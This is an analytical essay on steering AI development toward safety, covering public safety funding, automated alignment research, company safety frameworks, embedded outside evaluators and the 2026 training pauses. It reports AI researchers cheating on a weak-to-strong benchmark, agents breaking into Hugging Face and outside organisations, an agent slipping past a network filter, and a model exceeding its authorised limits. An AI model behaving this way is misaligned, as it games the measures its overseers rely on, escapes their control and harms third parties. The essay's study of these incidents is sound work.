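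AI differs from both cases because its methods can fall out of use in a few years, whereas a reactor design lasts for decades. Beraja and colleagues sorted the software in their study with a recurrent neural network, which they described as a frontier method, but by the time their paper came out, transformers had largely replaced such networks in language research. A government that funds a single method could therefore find that nobody uses it by the end of the grant.

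The hardware is harder to change because developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that are good at multiplying large tables of numbers. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines, a pattern she called the hardware lottery. A safer kind of AI that ran poorly on Nvidia's chips would start at a disadvantage much like design B's.

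Safety also has no obvious equivalent of a solar panel. Manufacturers can make a million panels and learn from each one, and buyers can compare panels by price per watt. Safety is not sold in units, and it is far from certain that early safety evaluations make later ones cheaper or better.

### What governments pay for

Defensive tools come closest to having a measurable product, and DARPA, a US military research agency, has paid for some. Its AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes to teams that built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the 2024 semi-final, the systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 25%. In the final a year later, they found 86% and fixed 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA arranged for the finalists to publish their systems so that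 defenders could use them for free. Attackers can also benefit from the part that finds flaws, but not from the part that repairs them.

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Partners including OpenAI and Microsoft later raised the total to about £27 million, and in February 2026 the project announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It is too early to judge the grants by their results.

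The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky projects, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Under the original design, researchers would model the part of the world in which a powerful AI acts, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes are acceptable. The AI would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan stays within agreed risk limits before anyone carried it out. The proof would be only as good as the model, and building an accurate model is probably manageable for a grid but much harder for anything that involves human behaviour.

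The two British programmes total £86 million (about $115 million) over several years, roughly a thousandth of private American investment in AI in 2024 alone. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because some of the private money also pays for safety research. Companies don't publish comparable figures for this research, so the true ratio is unknown. But even if only 1% of the private investment went to safety, it would be about nine times the funding of the two public programmes.

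Governments can still fund work that companies have little reason to do. They can pay researchers who don't depend on a developer for their salary, and require them to publish results that help every laboratory equally.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety funding would pay for much more research if AI could do the work. Anthropic tested whether it could in 2026 with nine "automated alignment researchers", copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings.

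They worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study a small-scale version in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score measures how much of the student's ability survives the teacher's mistakes:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

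Anthropic's human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. The AI researchers scored 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. On new data, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming. When Anthropic tried a method on a much larger model with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the AI researchers tried to cheat, for instance by noticing that the most common answer was usually right and telling the student to pick it.

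This is promising evidence about a narrow sort of problem, where a computer could score every attempt and the AI researchers could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Much of safety research has no such score. For example, nobody can yet compute how likely a model is to deceive its users in situations its developers haven't thought of. AI researchers that game an easy measure would probably game a vague one too.

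Automating research also doesn't favour safety by itself. A developer can use the same automated researchers to make models more capable, which is usually easier to score and brings in money. The effect on safety depends on how much computing power goes to each kind of work. A public funder could have some influence by paying for compute and designing good measures of safety, since thousands of automated researchers could now work on a well-defined problem at once. Even then, developers who feel safer may race faster, which would undo part of the gain.

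### Whether funders can change the direction

Safety research can also help developers build better products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human judgements about which of two behaviours was better, so that systems could learn goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on its language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same kind of training then helped make ChatGPT a success, and ChatGPT greatly sped up the race.

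Whether such research is still worth funding depends on how much it speeds up both the danger and the protection. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and the protection against it in 36, and that each unprotected month carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over the 12 unprotected months is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

| What the research does | Unprotected months | Chance of disaster |
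|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 22% |
| Brings the protection forward by 6 months | 6 | 11% |
| Also brings the danger forward by 3 months | 9 | 17% |
| Brings the danger forward by 8 months instead of 3 | 14 | 25% |

Research with some commercial use can still reduce the danger, but only if it advances protection more than capability. This favours projects that improve safety fairly directly, such as repairing software or detecting deception. Sandberg likewise expects the approach to work best for technologies with simple, direct effects and worst for general-purpose ones. This suggests that it would work poorly for AI, which is among the most general-purpose technologies.

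Critics also doubt that funders can pick the right direction. Hwang's record partly supports them. He chose sensible topics, but the breakthrough in few-shot learning came from a method he didn't recommend. A funder can reduce this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method open, as DARPA did in its cyber challenge. Small grants for many competing ideas also help, particularly in neglected areas, where Sandberg expects researchers to learn the most from the first studies.

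The size of the budgets is a harder problem to solve. Small sums can sometimes get a field started. In 2004 no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race for driverless cars, but five finished the second a year later, and a team from Stanford won the $2 million prize. Google soon hired several of the researchers, and companies went on to spend billions on driverless cars because they expected to make money. A public programme that develops a protection nobody wants to buy can't count on similar private investment.

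Nielsen (2024) treats steering research as a problem of institutions, including the market, which have to reward the development of safer technology. Germany supported solar power in this way by paying for the electricity as well as the research, so a manufacturer that made better panels could expect to sell them. AI safety research has had grants and prizes, but few customers will pay more for a model because it is safer.

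## What a single firm can change by its own commitments

Customers may not pay extra for a safer model, but a developer can still take precautions and hope that its rivals copy them. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. A leading firm adopts a practice that costs it time or money, the people its rivals depend on start to expect the same from everyone, and the rivals follow. No firm has to sign an agreement, so the approach avoids competition law's limits on joint slowdowns. Each step has its own conditions:

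1. **A leading firm adopts the practice.** It has to be close enough to the front for others to notice, and it has to keep the practice when the cost rises.
2. **Customers, staff and regulators come to expect it.** They have to care about the practice and be able to tell it from a cheap imitation.
3. **Rivals follow.** Copying has to cost them less than losing customers, staff or official goodwill, and they have to copy the conduct as well as the document that describes it.

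When rivals copy a practice that benefits them, it shows little about whether a firm's own commitments can change their behavior. OpenAI and Google soon adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, but it made their own products more useful. A better test is whether rivals copy a practice that slows them down.

### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with those abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

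Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised governments that they would publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. California and New York have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

The document went from one company's website into law in about two years. It is less clear how much of this Anthropic caused. The group now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government was already asking developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

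The frameworks seem to have changed some of what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July. Such safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists. The companies might have added them anyway, but a written threshold makes an awkward test result harder to ignore.

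Independent assessments are less favorable. In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored companies on how well they managed risk. Anthropic came first with only 35%, OpenAI got 33%, and Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI got between 18% and 22%. In another 2025 study, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the White House. The companies earned about half the available points on average, but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. The study could score only what companies disclosed, so undisclosed security measures would have earned nothing. The low score still fits the theory, because outsiders can't reward security measures they can't see.

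In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, the promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would consider a delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. That comes close to admitting that rivals had copied the framework without the restraint. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for a company that was behind.

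The revised policy relied more on published risk reports, which outsiders can check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

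### Promises that depend on rivals

Some commitments take effect only if a rival does something first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals believed this promise, it would reduce the pressure to hurry at the most dangerous point of the race. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are, and it has never announced that one qualified. It competes hard with Anthropic, which many people would consider the obvious candidate.

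Conditions can also free a firm from its promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies had such a clause, one release of this kind could allow all of them to loosen their requirements.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when restraint can last between two countries if one is ahead in AI. In its scenario, each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The stable outcome depends mainly on how large the lead is and how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be.

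| Situation | When it arises | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both fear a catastrophe so much that racing gains them nothing | Both pause |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will cheat | They pause only if they trust each other |
| Subversion | The leader fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway; the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
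| Preemption | They are nearly level, and fear of losing outweighs fear of a catastrophe | Both race |

If firms behave similarly, a promise to slow down when others do is most useful in the trust situation. It can do little for rivals who are nearly level and think the danger is modest. The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a developer can delay one AI model and continue its other work.

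### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after several researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating pace within the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it. This is an unusually good test of the race to the top because admitting evaluators is intrusive and a rival promised to do the same.

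Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, partly because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

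Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

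| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and tools, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

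Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access and reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have much less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and quotes a safety researcher who says none of the assessors can see the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice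 of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

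OpenAI followed Anthropic two months after the pledge, but with weaker access. Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. OpenAI said its programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and it was under heavy pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

A project that Anthropic and METR began before the September pledge provides the strongest evidence of what deep access can reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't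 the cause. Rivals and governments could not have learned this from released models alone.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the same argument will apply to many of the most important findings about dangerous research. Evaluators can partly address this by publishing conclusions without methods, as METR did, if people trust them enough.

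### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their own models had misbehaved.

| Announced | Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
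| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had breached outside organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent in training had slipped past a network filter, and others had probed government websites |
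| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | Six weeks for pre-training | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training is closest to what the race to the top requires, because the company says no incident forced it. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January and is using the time to shift engineers to safety and security work and to install computing systems that better protect its model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research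 the next one. Amodei described the delays as costly. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that markets will punish any restraint.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Anthropic stopped only part of its work, but suppose it had stopped completely for six weeks of the year. If it worked at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks, it would still make as much progress in that year as it used to make in 92 weeks, or about 21 months.

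It is hard to find a firm that slowed because a rival had. Each earlier pause followed incidents at the company that paused. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn while OpenAI held work back, and METR's fast estimate for Anthropic covers the same period. When Anthropic announced its November delay, OpenAI echoed its call for guardrails (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but a firm gives up much less by supporting rules for everyone than by delaying a model.

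A leader's pause may still be useful even if its rival keeps working through it. In the version of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits for either its rival or safety research to catch up. Both slow down only after that. A follower that keeps working through a six-week pause may therefore be acting as it would under that arrangement, but a follower that never intended to slow down would look the same.

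Developers and scientists have therefore asked governments to help. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, voiced support for Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a firm can hold back a risky product by itself, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's worry that competition makes firms less willing to do so.

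President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and said the United States would not put on the brakes. His administration thus accepted the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in his first essay, but not the slower pace. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for more than the White House Accord contains. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, risk assessments that cover models used only inside laboratories, and measures against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.

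### Whether a careful firm should compete at all

A firm can set an example at the frontier only by competing there, and critics argue that the harm from competing outweighs the benefit of the example. OpenAI took this approach before Anthropic did. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new firm attracted money and researchers that might not otherwise have gone into frontier models, and each gave the existing firms another rival.

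The critics' best example is the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT that November partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's existence hurried a rival even while Anthropic was holding back its own model. In Gan's scenario, too, adding a third laboratory that does almost no capability research to the existing two makes catastrophe slightly more likely.

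But that comparison leaves out the influence a careful laboratory hopes to have on the others. Anthropic's defenders reply that its founders could not have stopped OpenAI and Google by staying out of the race, and that without Anthropic the leading developers would all be firms with less interest in safety. They can point out that OpenAI would hardly have promised to match an evaluator scheme proposed by a small research institute. Frontier developers can also study the dangers of the newest models before outsiders have access to them.

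The reply is weaker if Anthropic behaves much like its rivals once it is in front. Its February revision and METR's finding both suggest that it does, and Nolan reports that safety campaigners who once saw the company as an ally have become increasingly critical. The November delay is evidence against this. A firm whose influence depends on staying in front will also find it hard to say when staying there has become too dangerous.

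To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know why rivals acted as they did. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI adopted its safety framework because of Anthropic's, and whether it brought forward releases because Anthropic was close. Some of these documents may come out in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the state filed in November over what it called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Hiring records would also help show whether most of Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have worked on capabilities at OpenAI or Google. If so, Anthropic's entry added less to the race than its size suggests.

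Release dates in early 2027 will also help show whether Anthropic's delay influenced its rivals. If they keep to the schedules they had before 30 November, the delay did not spread. If they bring releases forward to exploit Anthropic's absence, the delay may even have reduced safety elsewhere. A rival that postponed a model without an incident of its own, and gave up something its customers wanted, would be much better evidence for a race to the top than another published framework.
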